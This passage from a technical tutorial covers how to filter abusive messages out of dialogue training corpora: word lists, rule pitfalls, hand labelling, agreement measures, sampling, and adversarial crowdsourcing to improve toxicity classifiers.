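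Annotators and classifiers should see the context, and agreement with abuse should count as abuse. Replies that disagree with abuse are worth protecting from deletion, because there seem to be few of them. In the 5 million threads, the researchers' classifier confidently labelled only about 10,000 replies as disagreement, partly because it has difficulty recognising disagreement.

### From a single word to a whole forum

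Once a message breaks the policy, the developer has to decide how much else to delete. Suppose a filter catches both of Pete's insults in the bookshelf thread.

| Unit | What the filter deletes | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "idiot" | The remark about the dog stays, and so does the hostility |
| Message | Pete's two messages | Mara's answer seems to argue with nobody |
| Pair, judged by its reply | The two pairs that end with Pete's messages | Pete's remark about the dog stays as context for Mara's civil answer |
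| Pair, judged by reply and context | The same two pairs, and Mara's answer | The thread no longer shows anyone handling rudeness |
| Conversation | The whole exchange between Mara and Pete | In a long conversation, many harmless messages go too |
| Author | Everything Pete wrote in the corpus | His harmless messages go too |
| Forum | Every thread on the woodworking forum | Everyone's messages go |

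Judging a pair by its reply, and also checking whether the reply agrees with an abusive message, fits the policy above best. This removes replies the model shouldn't imitate while keeping the abusive messages it has to answer. Xu and colleagues used a stricter rule in one experiment, deleting a pair if their classifier flagged either the context or the reply. This left 70% of their Reddit data.

In another experiment they deleted every author with more than 12% of posts flagged, which left only 30% of the text because all of those authors' posts were removed, including the harmless ones. Many unsafe messages still remained, written by people who were rude too rarely to exceed the limit. Author removal suits a corpus in which a few people write most of the abuse, but it works poorly when many people each write a little.

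Filtering by author also depends on knowing who wrote each conversation. WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled form of their IP address, which everyone in an office or library may share. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, dropped 3,099 addresses that seemed to belong to shared networks, and with them 677,000 conversations, or about 218 per address. An author filter that used these addresses could delete hundreds of conversations because one person on the network was abusive.

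Removing whole forums takes the least computation but is the least precise option. Baheti and colleagues picked ten forums for their high share of offensive threads and the number of threads available. The list included r/Braincels and r/MGTOW, known for hostility towards women, but also r/TwoXChromosomes, r/lgbt and r/islam, where members of frequently attacked groups talk to each other. A developer who deleted all ten would lose much of what those groups say about themselves, and would be relying on a classifier that may misjudge the terms they use.

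### Why long conversations disappear

Deleting whole conversations hits long ones hardest. Let *p* be the probability that the filter flags a turn, and assume that flags are independent, so that a flag on one turn makes a flag on another neither more nor less likely. A turn escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* turns escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The filter therefore deletes the conversation with probability

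1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At *p* = 2%, the results are as follows.

| Turns | Conversations deleted | Unflagged turns deleted for each flagged turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 1 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 8 |
| 30 | 45.5% | 22 |

If a filter deletes every conversation that contains a flagged turn, and it flags one turn in fifty, it deletes almost half of all 30-turn conversations. If it wrongly flags just 0.5% of harmless turns, it deletes 14% of harmless conversations of that length.

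Flags cluster in real conversations, because one insult provokes another and some users are rude throughout. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations, reports that more toxic users received more toxic replies on every platform studied. Clustering reduces the number of conversations deleted. In the extreme case, where the filter flags every turn of a few conversations and none of the others, it deletes only 2% of conversations, however long they are.

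In WildChat, 10.46% of user turns and 6.58% of chatbot turns are flagged. If flags were independent across all turns, 16.4% of exchanges (one user turn and the chatbot's answer) would contain at least one. About 59% of conversations have a single exchange and the rest have two or more, so by this rough estimate, deleting every conversation with a flag would remove at least 22% of the corpus.

The actual loss was 19.4%, smaller than the estimated 22%. Zhao and colleagues released 1,039,785 conversations, and Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, count 837,989 in the version without flagged conversations. The true gap is wider, because the 22% was calculated as if every longer conversation had only two exchanges, and some had more than ten.

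### The third of WildChat that the filter removed

Filtering removed a bigger share of the later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M. According to Suh and colleagues, its makers removed 1.54 million toxic conversations from the full version, leaving 3,199,860. The removed conversations were therefore 32% of a total of about 4.74 million.

The deletions don't show that a third of conversations with chatbots are abusive, because sexual content dominated the flags in the first release and one flagged message can get a long conversation deleted. In the later data, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports huge spikes in daily conversations towards the end of the period, and Suh and colleagues found that more than 330,000 of the conversations in the cleaned version were duplicates. If the deleted conversations were as repetitive, a few heavy users or automated scripts could account for many of them.

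What counts as "non-toxic" also depends on the settings a team chooses. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a study of whether chatbots need to see their earlier answers, filtered WildChat conversations with Detoxify at a threshold of 0.7, which lets far more through than the 0.1 that WildChat's creators used on the first release. The user simulator's developers were stricter and removed further conversations from the cleaned version. A developer who downloads a cleaned corpus should check its filtering policy before relying on it, because someone else chose that policy for another purpose.

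### Deleting, masking, labelling or restricting access

Deletion is simple but irreversible in the released copy. A developer who later wants to train an abuse classifier, or to teach a chatbot to answer hostile people, has to go back to the raw data. Three other treatments keep more of the text.

Masking replaces the offending words with a placeholder. "Nobody asked you, idiot" becomes "Nobody asked you" followed by a blank, which is still rude, and the model may learn to produce the blank. The remark about the dog contains no word to mask. Masks can also destroy meaning, including when developers use them to hide personal details. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how a chatbot's memory affects the variety of its answers, discarded conversations with placeholders for personal details because they could hide key information about users' preferences. Masking works better for personal details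 and the occasional quoted slur than for insults.

Developers can label unsafe text instead of deleting it. Xu and colleagues used a classifier to label every reply in their Reddit data as safe or unsafe, and added the label to the end of the context during training. When generating replies, they always set the label to "safe". A classifier then flagged 6.1% of the model's replies to Reddit threads, compared with 16.1% for a similar model trained without labels.

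When they set the label to "unsafe", the figure rose to 74.4%. The model had learned to be abusive on request, which is a serious drawback if other people can change the label. Labels also seem to have less effect when developers add them late. Fine-tuning a larger finished model with the same labels only reduced flagged replies from 10.0% to 8.0%. When Baheti and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT with a "safe" label, its rate of offensive replies to offensive threads stayed at 29.6%.

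Restricting access to a dataset leaves the decision about what to delete to whoever trains on it. The maintainers of *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 publicly shared chatbot conversations, keep toxic output in the dataset and approve each access request by hand. Applicants must agree to apply their own filtering before training a model on it. By contrast, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, describes the cleaned WildChat, with 3.2 million conversations, as the public, non-gated release.

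## Writing rules and word lists

Once developers have a policy, they can write rules for the abuse that is easiest to recognise. Most of these rules match words, and a few filter by where a message was posted.

### Six steps and six messages

A word filter first normalises the text by converting different ways of writing the same character or word into one form. It then splits the text into words, looks for entries from the list, cancels any match that an exception covers, and logs the remaining matches. Finally, people read a sample of the text removed for each entry.

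This pseudocode has a list of three insults and one exception.

```
list       = idiot, ass, cow
exceptions = "the idiot by dostoevsky"

for each pair:
    text  = lower-case copy of the reply, Unicode variants unified
    words = text split at everything except letters and digits
    in each word with at least one letter:
        change 0 to o, 1 to i, 3 to e, 4 to a, 5 to s
    hits  = every place where the words match a list entry
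    drop the hits that lie inside an exception
    log the pair, the entry and the reply for each remaining hit
    delete the pair if any hits remain

for each entry in the log:
    people read 50 of its removals, chosen at random
```

The filter checks only the reply, because the policy in the previous section keeps an abusive context if the reply is civil. It works on a copy, so the pairs it keeps have their original spelling. Here is what it does with six invented replies.

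| Reply | Hit | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody asked you, idiot." | idiot | Delete | Yes |
| "Nobody asked you, 1di0t." | idiot, after normalising | Delete | Yes |
| "Assemble it before you paint it." | None, because "assemble" is one word | Keep | Yes |
| "I'm reading The Idiot by Dostoevsky." | idiot, cancelled by the exception | Keep | Yes |
| "We have one cow and six hens." | cow | Delete | No |
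| "You built that? 🤡" | None | Keep | No |

Two of the filter's three deletions are correct, and it finds two of the three insults, so its precision and recall are both 67%. Developers can fix the wrong deletion and the missed insult, but each fix causes new mistakes.

### Choosing the words

Which words go on the list depends on the policy. A project that keeps friendly swearing should leave "damn" off its list, even though most ready-made lists include words like it.

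Developers often reuse a list compiled for another purpose. The best-known is *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, from the stock-photo company Shutterstock. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) explains that its compilers wanted to keep certain words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. They chose entries by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" Listing "sex" makes sense for that purpose because a search engine loses little by not suggesting it, but excluding the word from a training corpus also removes health advice and news reports.

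Google used this list to clean C4, a huge collection of English web pages for training language models, and deleted every page with a listed word. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4* gives 393.4 million training pages without the word filter and 364.9 million with it, so the list removed 7.3% of pages. The files shrank by about a fifth, from 380 to 305 gigabytes, which means the deleted pages were on average about three times as long as the others. Longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word, as are longer conversations.

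Different lists also find different kinds of abuse. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) applied two lists to web sentences that mentioned named people. The Shutterstock list matched mostly sexual words and removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the mentions, depending on the group of people. A list derived from Hatebase, a collection of hate-speech terms, matched words about race and women and removed less than 1%.

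Developers can test a word list on a small labelled set before running it on the whole corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used this method for a list meant to remove text about AI systems turning against people, but it suits any blocklist, including one for abuse. The labelled set had 529 documents, 230 of them unwanted, and the goal was a list that caught all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The limit matters because any list can catch every unwanted document if it includes enough common words.

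Even if the list caught all 230 documents, its true miss rate could be as high as 1.3% (at 95% confidence), assuming the documents were a fresh random sample. The rate could be higher still if people had tuned the list on those same documents, so a second labelled set is worth the effort.

Developers can also lengthen a list automatically. *Toxic Subword Pruning for Dialogue Response Generation on Large Language Models* (2024) describes asking a language model to paraphrase each listed word, then adding the paraphrases to the list. The longer list usually worked better at keeping toxic words out of a chatbot's replies. Someone should review the additions before using them to filter training data, because a paraphrase of an insult such as "cow" might be a harmless word such as "cattle".

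### Words inside words and words with two meanings

In 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from creating accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Programmers call this error the Scunthorpe problem. Matching only whole words prevents most of these errors, which is why "Assemble" is not filtered out in the table.

The list now needs every form of each word, because an entry for "idiot" no longer catches "idiots" or "idiotic". English has few endings, but the Polish section of *LDNOOBW V2*, an expanded multilingual list, has 12,639 entries because it includes grammatical variations. The Swedish section has 304. Cutting words down to their stems shortens the list, but it can give an insult and a harmless word the same stem.

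Whole-word matching also depends on which characters the program treats as letters. C4's original code looked for a listed word with a character other than *a* to *z* on each side. It didn't count "é" as a letter, so a list containing "tit" would match "Bon appétit!" The pattern also required a character before the word, so a listed word at the very start of a line was missed. In *Censored pattern*, a discussion among developers of the forum software Discourse, one developer describes the same trouble with a standard shorthand for word boundaries and suggests leaving boundaries out for other languages, which would bring back the Scunthorpe problem.

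Removing accents before matching would keep the filter from flagging "appétit", but it would also turn the Spanish "año" (year) into "ano" (anus), so each language needs its own accent rules.

Whole-word matching can't distinguish a word's abusive uses from its innocent ones. Developers can add exceptions, such as the Dostoevsky title in the pseudocode, but they have to think of each one or find it in the log. The filter would still remove "I'm halfway through The Idiot." A broader exception for "the idiot" would keep that message, but it would also keep "Ignore the idiot."

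Another fix is to require a second word nearby. For example, the filter could delete a sentence containing "cow" only when "you" is among the three words before it. This catches "You stupid cow" and keeps some harmless mentions of cows, but it misses "What a cow" and deletes "Have you milked the cow?" These rules also take longer to write and test than single-word rules.

Exceptions can't cover every legitimate use. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) notes that blocklists wrongly remove academic, rhetorical and explanatory uses of listed words. In dialogue, they also remove objections such as "Don't call her an idiot". If a word is often harmless and its meaning depends on the whole sentence, it's usually better to leave it off the list and rely on the classifier.

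### Altered spellings and emoji

People disguise insults to get past filters, or sometimes for fun. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes several versions of many letters. Its compatibility normalisation converts the wide "ｉｄｉｏｔ" to ordinary letters, but it doesn't convert a Cyrillic "і" to the Latin "i" that looks the same. That requires a separate table of look-alikes. Applying the table everywhere would garble Russian and Ukrainian words, so it's safer to apply it only to words that mix alphabets.

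Changing digits to letters can also create false matches. If the filter did this to every number, a price of 455 would become "ass". The pseudocode avoids this by changing digits only in words that contain a letter, but it still turns "Galaxy A55", the name of a phone, into "Galaxy ass". An exception for "A55" would fix this, but it would also let through messages that use that spelling as an insult.

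Writers also stretch words, as in "idiooot". Reducing each run of repeated letters to one catches this, but it also turns "ass" into "as", and a filter that looked for "as" would delete much of the corpus. Shortening runs to two letters keeps "ass" intact but leaves "idioot". Checking both versions of each word catches more insults but also produces more accidental matches.

Rules based on sound are even riskier. In 2008, the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's name because its filter flagged the first syllable as sounding like an obscenity. The town had to add its name to the filter's list of exceptions.

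Emoji cause a different problem, because the filter above splits text at everything except letters and digits and so discards the clown emoji before looking for insults. Developers can treat each emoji as a word, but a rule that deletes every message with a clown also deletes "The 🤡 arrives at three, after the cake." Requiring "you" in the same message would catch the insult in the table and keep the message about the cake, but it would also delete "Did you book the 🤡?" Emoji also acquire new meanings quickly, so someone has to keep the list up to date.

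### Languages written without spaces

Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so the filter can't use spaces to separate them. Searching for a listed string anywhere in the text brings back the Scunthorpe problem. For example, the Chinese 他妈 is a short form of a common curse, but it also appears in 他妈妈, "his mother", so a list containing it would match the Chinese sentence for "His mother has arrived."

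A word segmenter, a program that predicts where words begin and end, can separate "his" from "mother" here, but it adds computing time and makes mistakes, especially with the slang and deliberate misspellings common in abuse. If it splits an insult in the wrong place, the whole-word match fails.

Chinese also has many characters that sound alike, and writers replace a listed character with a harmless one that readers will hear as the insult. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) tests a simple filter that accepts every string that might be a disguised toxic word. On a set of disguised Chinese messages, this method restored the original words with a precision of only 9.74%, so about nine in ten corrections were wrong. A version that used a language model to discard harmless candidates reached 90.41%, with a mild drop in recall.

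That second step is no longer a simple rule, and it needs much more computation. Disguised wording also remains a problem. *IPKE-MoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes existing Chinese detectors as poor at recognising indirect variants.

### Reading removals one entry at a time

A random sample of all removals will contain mostly removals caused by a few common entries. It may miss a rare entry that is always wrong, so people should read a separate sample for each entry. If 50 sampled removals for an entry are all correct, its error rate is probably below 6%.

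However, reading 50 removals per word is impractical for a long list. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), an English web corpus, used a list of 36,289 words, which would mean reading up to 1.8 million examples. Reviewers can start with the words that cause the most removals.

Counting the matches for each entry on a word list is a quick way to find the worst mistakes. When Stranisci and Hardmeier did this for the Hatebase list, the five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white". For the Shutterstock list, they included "dick". Every sentence in the study mentioned a named person, so some of those matches were probably the name Dick.

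The log should record every match, not just the first. C4's code stopped at the first listed word and added one to a single total for the whole list, so nobody could tell which words caused the removals. A full log also shows how many replies removing an entry would restore. If "cow" matched 900 replies and 200 of them also matched "idiot", taking "cow" off the list would restore only 700.

### Excluding whole forums and websites

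Some rules filter messages by source rather than wording. *DialoGPT* (2019) drew its training data from Reddit comments posted between 2005 and 2017 and excluded many forums that were likely to contain offensive content. It also removed any remaining example whose reply contained a phrase from a large blocklist. These and several other rules left 147 million dialogues.

Excluding a forum removes abuse that no word list would catch, including in-jokes and coded insults, but it also removes every harmless message in the forum.

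*GODEL* (2022), a later dialogue model, went further. Its developers removed forums that were marked not safe for work or that Reddit had banned, filtered the rest by keyword, and dropped replies that looked like trolling, such as those with many downvotes. Votes are useful because readers have already judged the message in context, but people also vote down unpopular opinions, and in a hostile forum they may vote up insults. The filtering left 25% of the data, and the developers warned that it still contained bias and toxicity expressed without openly offensive words.

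Web corpora use lists of sites in the same way. WanJuan-CC blocks about 13 million domain names. Its word list is deliberately conservative, leaving out words likely to delete too much text, and classifiers are used to catch what the list misses. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) points out that site lists may work well against pornography but don't directly address other toxic text, which also appears on ordinary sites. Dialogue data has the same problem, since people also insult each other on forums about ordinary subjects such as woodworking.

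### Why rules run first

Rules are fast because a program can combine thousands of listed phrases into one search structure (the standard method is the Aho–Corasick algorithm) and find them all in a single pass through the text. The search time hardly depends on the length of the list. A BERT-sized classifier performs well over a hundred million arithmetic operations for each token, so it helps to delete the obvious cases with rules first.

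Anyone can see why a rule deleted a message, and the rule is easy to correct. If "married to" is on the list by mistake, a developer deletes the entry and runs the filter again on the raw data. Correcting a classifier usually means finding or labelling more examples and retraining it, which may change how it classifies other messages. Both corrections require the raw corpus, so developers should keep it.

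This transparency helps outsiders only if developers publish their rules. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering in general terms, without the code or the results. The description of safety filtering for one of Google's Gemma models gave little detail beyond the use of rules and classifiers.

### A rule filter for five languages

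In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, Haznitrama and Oh (2026) used rules to clean data for testing translation systems. They took film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, had ten systems translate them, and had language models reply as the listeners. They then searched all this text for personal information, profanity, insults and slurs in the four languages and English.

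The filter removed 188 of 3,000 single-turn examples, 185 for offensive content and 3 for personal information. It also removed 15 conversations with a fixed script (about 2% of the total) and 40 in which simulated users replied freely or followed an outline (about 7%).

Each single-turn example came with two original lines, 20 translations (ten in each direction) and 20 simulated replies, and a match in any of these 42 texts removed the example for every system. This rule removed 6% of the examples. If matches were independent, a match in just one text in 650 would be enough to cause that loss, so it doesn't mean that 6% of subtitles are offensive. The strict rule made sense here because the systems had to be compared on the same examples, but it would be wasteful for training data.

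The losses also differed sharply between languages.

| Language pair | Examples removed, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Bengali–Indonesian | 60 |
| Bengali–Korean | 49 |
| Arabic–Bengali | 30 |
| Indonesian–Korean | 28 |
| Arabic–Indonesian | 20 |
| Arabic–Korean | 1 |

Nearly all the removals involved Bengali or Indonesian. The subtitles or simulated replies in those languages may have been cruder, or the word lists for those languages may have included an ordinary word. The totals don't show which explanation is right, but a count of matches for each entry could. Haznitrama and Oh warn that the filter may miss indirect or new expressions and flag words that are offensive only in some contexts.

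### Abuse made of ordinary words

Xu and colleagues also ran their word list and classifier on several models' replies to the same 2,000 Reddit histories. The results show how much abuse can remain even when the listed words are absent. GPT-2, a general language model, is a useful comparison because, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had filtered its training data for offensive language.

| Source of replies | Contained a listed word | Flagged by the classifier |
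|---|---|---|
| People on Reddit | 8.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-2 | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| DialoGPT | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| DialoGPT, replies of at least 20 tokens | 0.2% | 10.0% |

DialoGPT almost never used a listed word, yet the classifier flagged more than a fifth of its ordinary replies (the paper's text gives 19.9%). DialoGPT was far cleaner than GPT-2 by the word list but worse by the classifier.

The exact rate depends on how the model generates replies. Requiring longer replies halved the rate on Reddit contexts but raised it from 4.4% to 7.9% on ConvAI2's politer conversations. People reached a similar verdict on the 180 conversations designed to provoke chatbots, finding 52.8% of DialoGPT's ordinary replies acceptable, compared with 59.4% of GPT-2's.

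Filtering DialoGPT's data may well explain why the chatbot used so few listed words, but the filtering didn't remove enough hostility to make it safe. Xu and colleagues had no unfiltered version of DialoGPT to test, so these results don't prove that the filtering was useless.

In another experiment, the researchers left the training data alone and banned listed words while their own chatbot was writing. The chatbot builds several candidate replies at once, and the program blocked any that used a listed word. The share of replies with such words fell from 1.7% to zero, but the classifier's flag rate fell only from 10.0% of about 2,000 replies to 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with another. Banning a list of gendered words lowered it to 9.4%, nearly as much as the first list of offensive words.

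The ban hardly affected how closely the chatbot's replies resembled human ones, but the researchers dropped the method because the chatbot could still be offensive using only permitted words. For example, it answered the claim that women belong in the home with "They sure do", which contains nothing that a developer could put on a list of banned words.

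## Labelling dialogue pairs by hand

No word list will catch Pete's remark about the dog, but a classifier might if people first label enough similar remarks. The team behind LCCC collected 110,000 labels, but these were for noise in general, so a team that wants to detect abuse needs its own set, labelled under its own policy.

### What raters see and what they answer

Raters need context to recognise replies that agree with abuse, but they should see no more of it than the classifier will. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026), people labelled comments on German political parties' TikTok videos for hostility towards immigrants. Neither the raters nor the classifiers saw the videos, which made some comments hard to interpret but meant that no label depended on information the classifiers lacked. For dialogue, raters and the classifier should see context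 cut to the same length.

Seeing the context can also mislead raters. Someone who has just read an insult may mark the civil answer to it as abusive. Separate questions make this less likely, and for most of the policy above, two are enough:

1. Does the reply itself insult, threaten or attack anyone?
2. Does the reply agree with an abusive message in the context?

Annotators label a pair abusive if they answer yes to either question. When "They sure do" is the reply to the claim that women belong in the home, the answer is no to the first question and yes to the second, so the pair is abusive. For Mara's answer to Pete, both answers are no, so the pair is not abusive. Labelling sexual content would need a third question.

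Hakimi and colleagues first ran a pilot in which raters gave a single verdict on each comment, and the raters hardly agreed. The researchers then asked two questions instead, first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. With separate questions, the researchers could also see that raters disagreed more often on the second.

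Raters also need a written guide with definitions and examples. For *A Manually Annotated Chinese Corpus for Non-task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) had people grade replies from 1 to 5 for quality. Their guide defined each grade and illustrated it with replies to the same message, "Hey, Beijing, I'm coming", so raters could compare the grades directly. A guide for labelling abuse could similarly contrast a friendly insult, a quoted insult and a real one.

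The first draft of a labelling guide usually has gaps. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that clarifying a vague guide increased agreement among people labelling political texts. They recommend applying the guide by hand to a small random sample, then revising the guide before labelling the rest.

### How many raters, and who settles disputes

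Extra raters are most useful on the test set, because wrong test labels distort every later measurement, while a few wrong training labels do a classifier little harm. Hakimi and colleagues had six raters label the same 250 comments and three label each of another 950. They evaluated on these 1,200 comments, using the majority vote as the label, and trained on another 3,800, each labelled by one person.

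To check the majority vote, an expert labelled 120 of the 1,200 comments without seeing the raters' answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the raters were unanimous.

Raters can also settle disputes by discussion. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled messages that people had sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. Two researchers reviewed each message, and the team discussed every conflict until they agreed. Discussion takes time, and a persuasive rater can talk another out of a correct label.

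Li and colleagues instead discarded disputed replies, removing 23,815 of 105,825 (23%) because their two grades were at least two points apart. Discarding makes the labels more consistent, but it removes the hardest cases, so a classifier tested on the rest will look better than it is.

Developers should set aside the test data before training anything and split the data by thread, not by pair. The four pairs in the bookshelf thread share messages, so if one pair went into training and another into the test set, the classifier would be tested on text it was trained on.

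### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two raters who mark almost everything as harmless will agree most of the time even if they are guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

| | Ben: abusive | Ben: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: abusive | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Ana: harmless | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

They agree on 94 pairs, so the observed agreement *p*ₒ is 0.94. The chance agreement *p*ₑ is what they would reach if each kept the same totals but assigned the labels at random. Both would say "abusive" with probability 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008 and "harmless" with probability 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828, which makes *p*ₑ = 0.836. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

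κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.63.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If Ben had marked all 100 pairs as harmless, he would still have agreed with Ana on 90, but kappa would be 0.

Lin and colleagues report 96.11% agreement between raters in a trial of 720 messages, 7.22% of which were toxic. Two raters who each marked 7.22% of messages at random would agree 86.6% of the time. If the 96.11% is an average over pairs of raters, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.71. This is good agreement, but less impressive than the raw percentage suggests.

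Kappa is unreliable when abuse is very rare. If two annotators each marked one pair out of 100 as abusive, and chose different pairs, they would agree on 98 pairs but have a kappa of −0.01. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), in which people and language models coded research papers, reports the same problem with rare categories. It's better to measure agreement on a sample with plenty of abusive pairs, and to publish the raw table too.

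Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Published values for abuse are moderate. Xu and colleagues report 0.53 when raters judged whether messages from conversations with chatbots were offensive, and 0.41 when they also had to name the type of offence. Hakimi and colleagues got 0.43 to 0.49 when they asked raters two questions. Their pilot, which asked only one question, reached only 0.175 on Fleiss's kappa, a similar measure.

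Agreement much lower than this suggests a problem with the labelling guide, and a project that reports much higher agreement should explain how it handled disputes. Li and colleagues, for example, report a kappa of 80%, but they measured it after removing the replies on which raters differed most.

### Finding abuse when it is rare

If 2% of pairs are abusive, 10,000 random pairs contain about 200 abusive ones. Hakimi and colleagues paid about 8 cents per comment. At that price, 10,000 labels would cost around $830, or $4 per abusive pair. If half the pairs went into the test set, it would contain about 100 abusive ones, and a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

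Developers can find more abuse for the same money by choosing which pairs the raters read, but each shortcut biases the sample.

| Method | What raters read | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any pair | None, but most of the labels are "harmless" |
| Keyword-led | Pairs with a listed word | Leaves out abuse made of ordinary words |
| Forum-led | Pairs from hostile forums | The classifier may learn the forums' topics and slang |
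| Score-led | Pairs that an existing classifier scores highly | Repeats that classifier's blind spots |

A sample chosen by keyword should include many harmless uses of each word, or the classifier will learn to treat the word itself as abuse. Sampling from forums known for hostility can find abusive remarks that contain none of the keywords, but it misses those posted elsewhere.

Developers can correct for a biased sample if they know how likely each pair was to be chosen. Suppose an existing classifier gives 30,000 of the million pairs in a corpus a score above 0.5. Raters read 1,000 of these and find 400 abusive. They also read 1,000 of the 970,000 low-scoring pairs and find 8 abusive.

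The first group therefore contains about 12,000 abusive pairs and the second about 7,800, for an overall base rate of 2%. The raters found 408 abusive pairs, ten times as many as in a random sample of the same size. Only 8 of these came from the low-scoring group, but that group contains nearly 40% of all the abuse, which a developer who skipped the group would miss.

Another option is active learning, which repeatedly uses the classifier to choose the next examples to label. It picks those expected to improve the classifier most, such as those with the least certain predictions. Hakimi and colleagues tested four versions, starting from 30 labels and adding 500. None reliably did better than labelling random comments. However, a language model had already narrowed the pool to comments about immigration, so active learning may be more useful on an unfiltered corpus where abuse is rare.

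### How ToxicChat left out the easy messages

To reduce the number of messages people had to read, Lin and colleagues ran their 720 trial messages through Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity. No threshold separated toxic messages cleanly from harmless ones, but a very low score was a good sign that a message was harmless. They decided to label everything below 10^−1.43, or about 0.037, as non-toxic without reading it. In the trial, this rule missed 1 of 48 toxic messages and cut the labelling work by about 60%.

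In the main collection, Lin and colleagues used Perspective to clear 4,668 of 7,599 messages this way and read the rest themselves. They then labelled 2,756 more messages entirely by hand. After they removed unsuitable items, the dataset had 10,166 messages, 5,634 of them labelled by hand. They also ran GPT-4 over the messages they had marked harmless to find toxic ones they had missed.

Leaving 4,668 messages unread was probably worth the risk. About 437 trial messages fell below the threshold and one was toxic, so at that rate the unread messages would include about 11 toxic ones. But this estimate is uncertain because it rests on 1 miss among only 48 toxic messages. The true share of toxic messages missed could be as high as 11%, and the researchers had chosen the threshold using the same 48. Reading a few hundred of the unread messages at random would have given a better estimate.

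### Twenty million labels that nobody wrote

In *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision* (2018), Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues combined keywords, forums and scores to label 20 million Reddit comments without anyone reading them. The method is called semi-supervised because a small amount of human labelling guides a much larger amount of automatic labelling.

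They began with a blocklist of more than 800 words and ranked over 5,000 forums by the share of listed words. For a first training set, they sampled comments from the 144 forums where the share was above 1% and labelled them all sensitive. They labelled comments from the 2,802 forums below 0.2% as non-sensitive.

The labels in this first set are imprecise. A compliment in a foul-mouthed forum gets the label "sensitive", and the remark about the dog gets "non-sensitive" if Pete posts it in a polite woodworking forum.

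For the second set, the team trained a classifier on about 160,000 human-labelled Wikipedia comments. They took 10 million comments from the most sensitive forums: 7 million that the classifier scored above 0.8 and 3 million that contained a listed word. They took another 10 million from the least sensitive forums, choosing comments that scored below 0.3 and contained no listed word.

The second set has cleaner labels, but it leaves out many of the cases most important for training a classifier. The remark about the dog had a hypothetical score of 0.55, so neither half would include it. Jo's compliment would count as sensitive in one of the ruder forums if "damn" were on the list.

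A classifier trained on this set still did well on 5,929 hand-labelled messages to chatbots. Half of those messages had four words or fewer, though, so the test is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles long or subtle replies. Automatic labels like these are an easy way to start, but raters still have to supply the ambiguous examples.

### Asking people to fool the classifier

Developers can pay people to write subtle abuse instead of searching for it. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments, then asked crowdworkers for messages that it would accept but that wouldn't be "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online." Workers could earn up to five points in a game, with two tries for each point, but the points had no cash value. Half the time they also got a topic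 to write about, such as bowling or Gouda cheese.

After every 1,000 messages that fooled the classifier, the researchers retrained it and asked the workers to fool both the new version and the original. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier.

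| | No classifier | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with profanity | 18.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Messages with the word "not" | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 9.8% |

Workers stopped swearing because it didn't work. People compared 100 messages of each kind and found figurative language in 19% of the first-round messages and 11% of the ordinary ones. Some messages also relied on knowledge of the world, such as the fact that many cultures find eating cats offensive.

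The researchers then showed workers part of a friendly conversation and asked for an offensive reply. The average score rose to 2.89 even though the workers faced the best classifier so far, because the meaning of a reply could now depend on the context. In one conversation, a speaker says they love to read, and the worker answers, "reading the menu doesnt count". Messages also became shorter, averaging 37 characters, down from 46 in the third round.

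This method produces the kind of abuse that word lists miss, but the data isn't a sample of real conversation. The offensive messages came from people playing a game and the safe ones from ConvAI2, the politely written corpus described earlier, so a classifier could partly learn to tell the two sources apart. The researchers also fixed the share of offensive messages at 10%, so precision measured on this data won't hold for a corpus with a different share.

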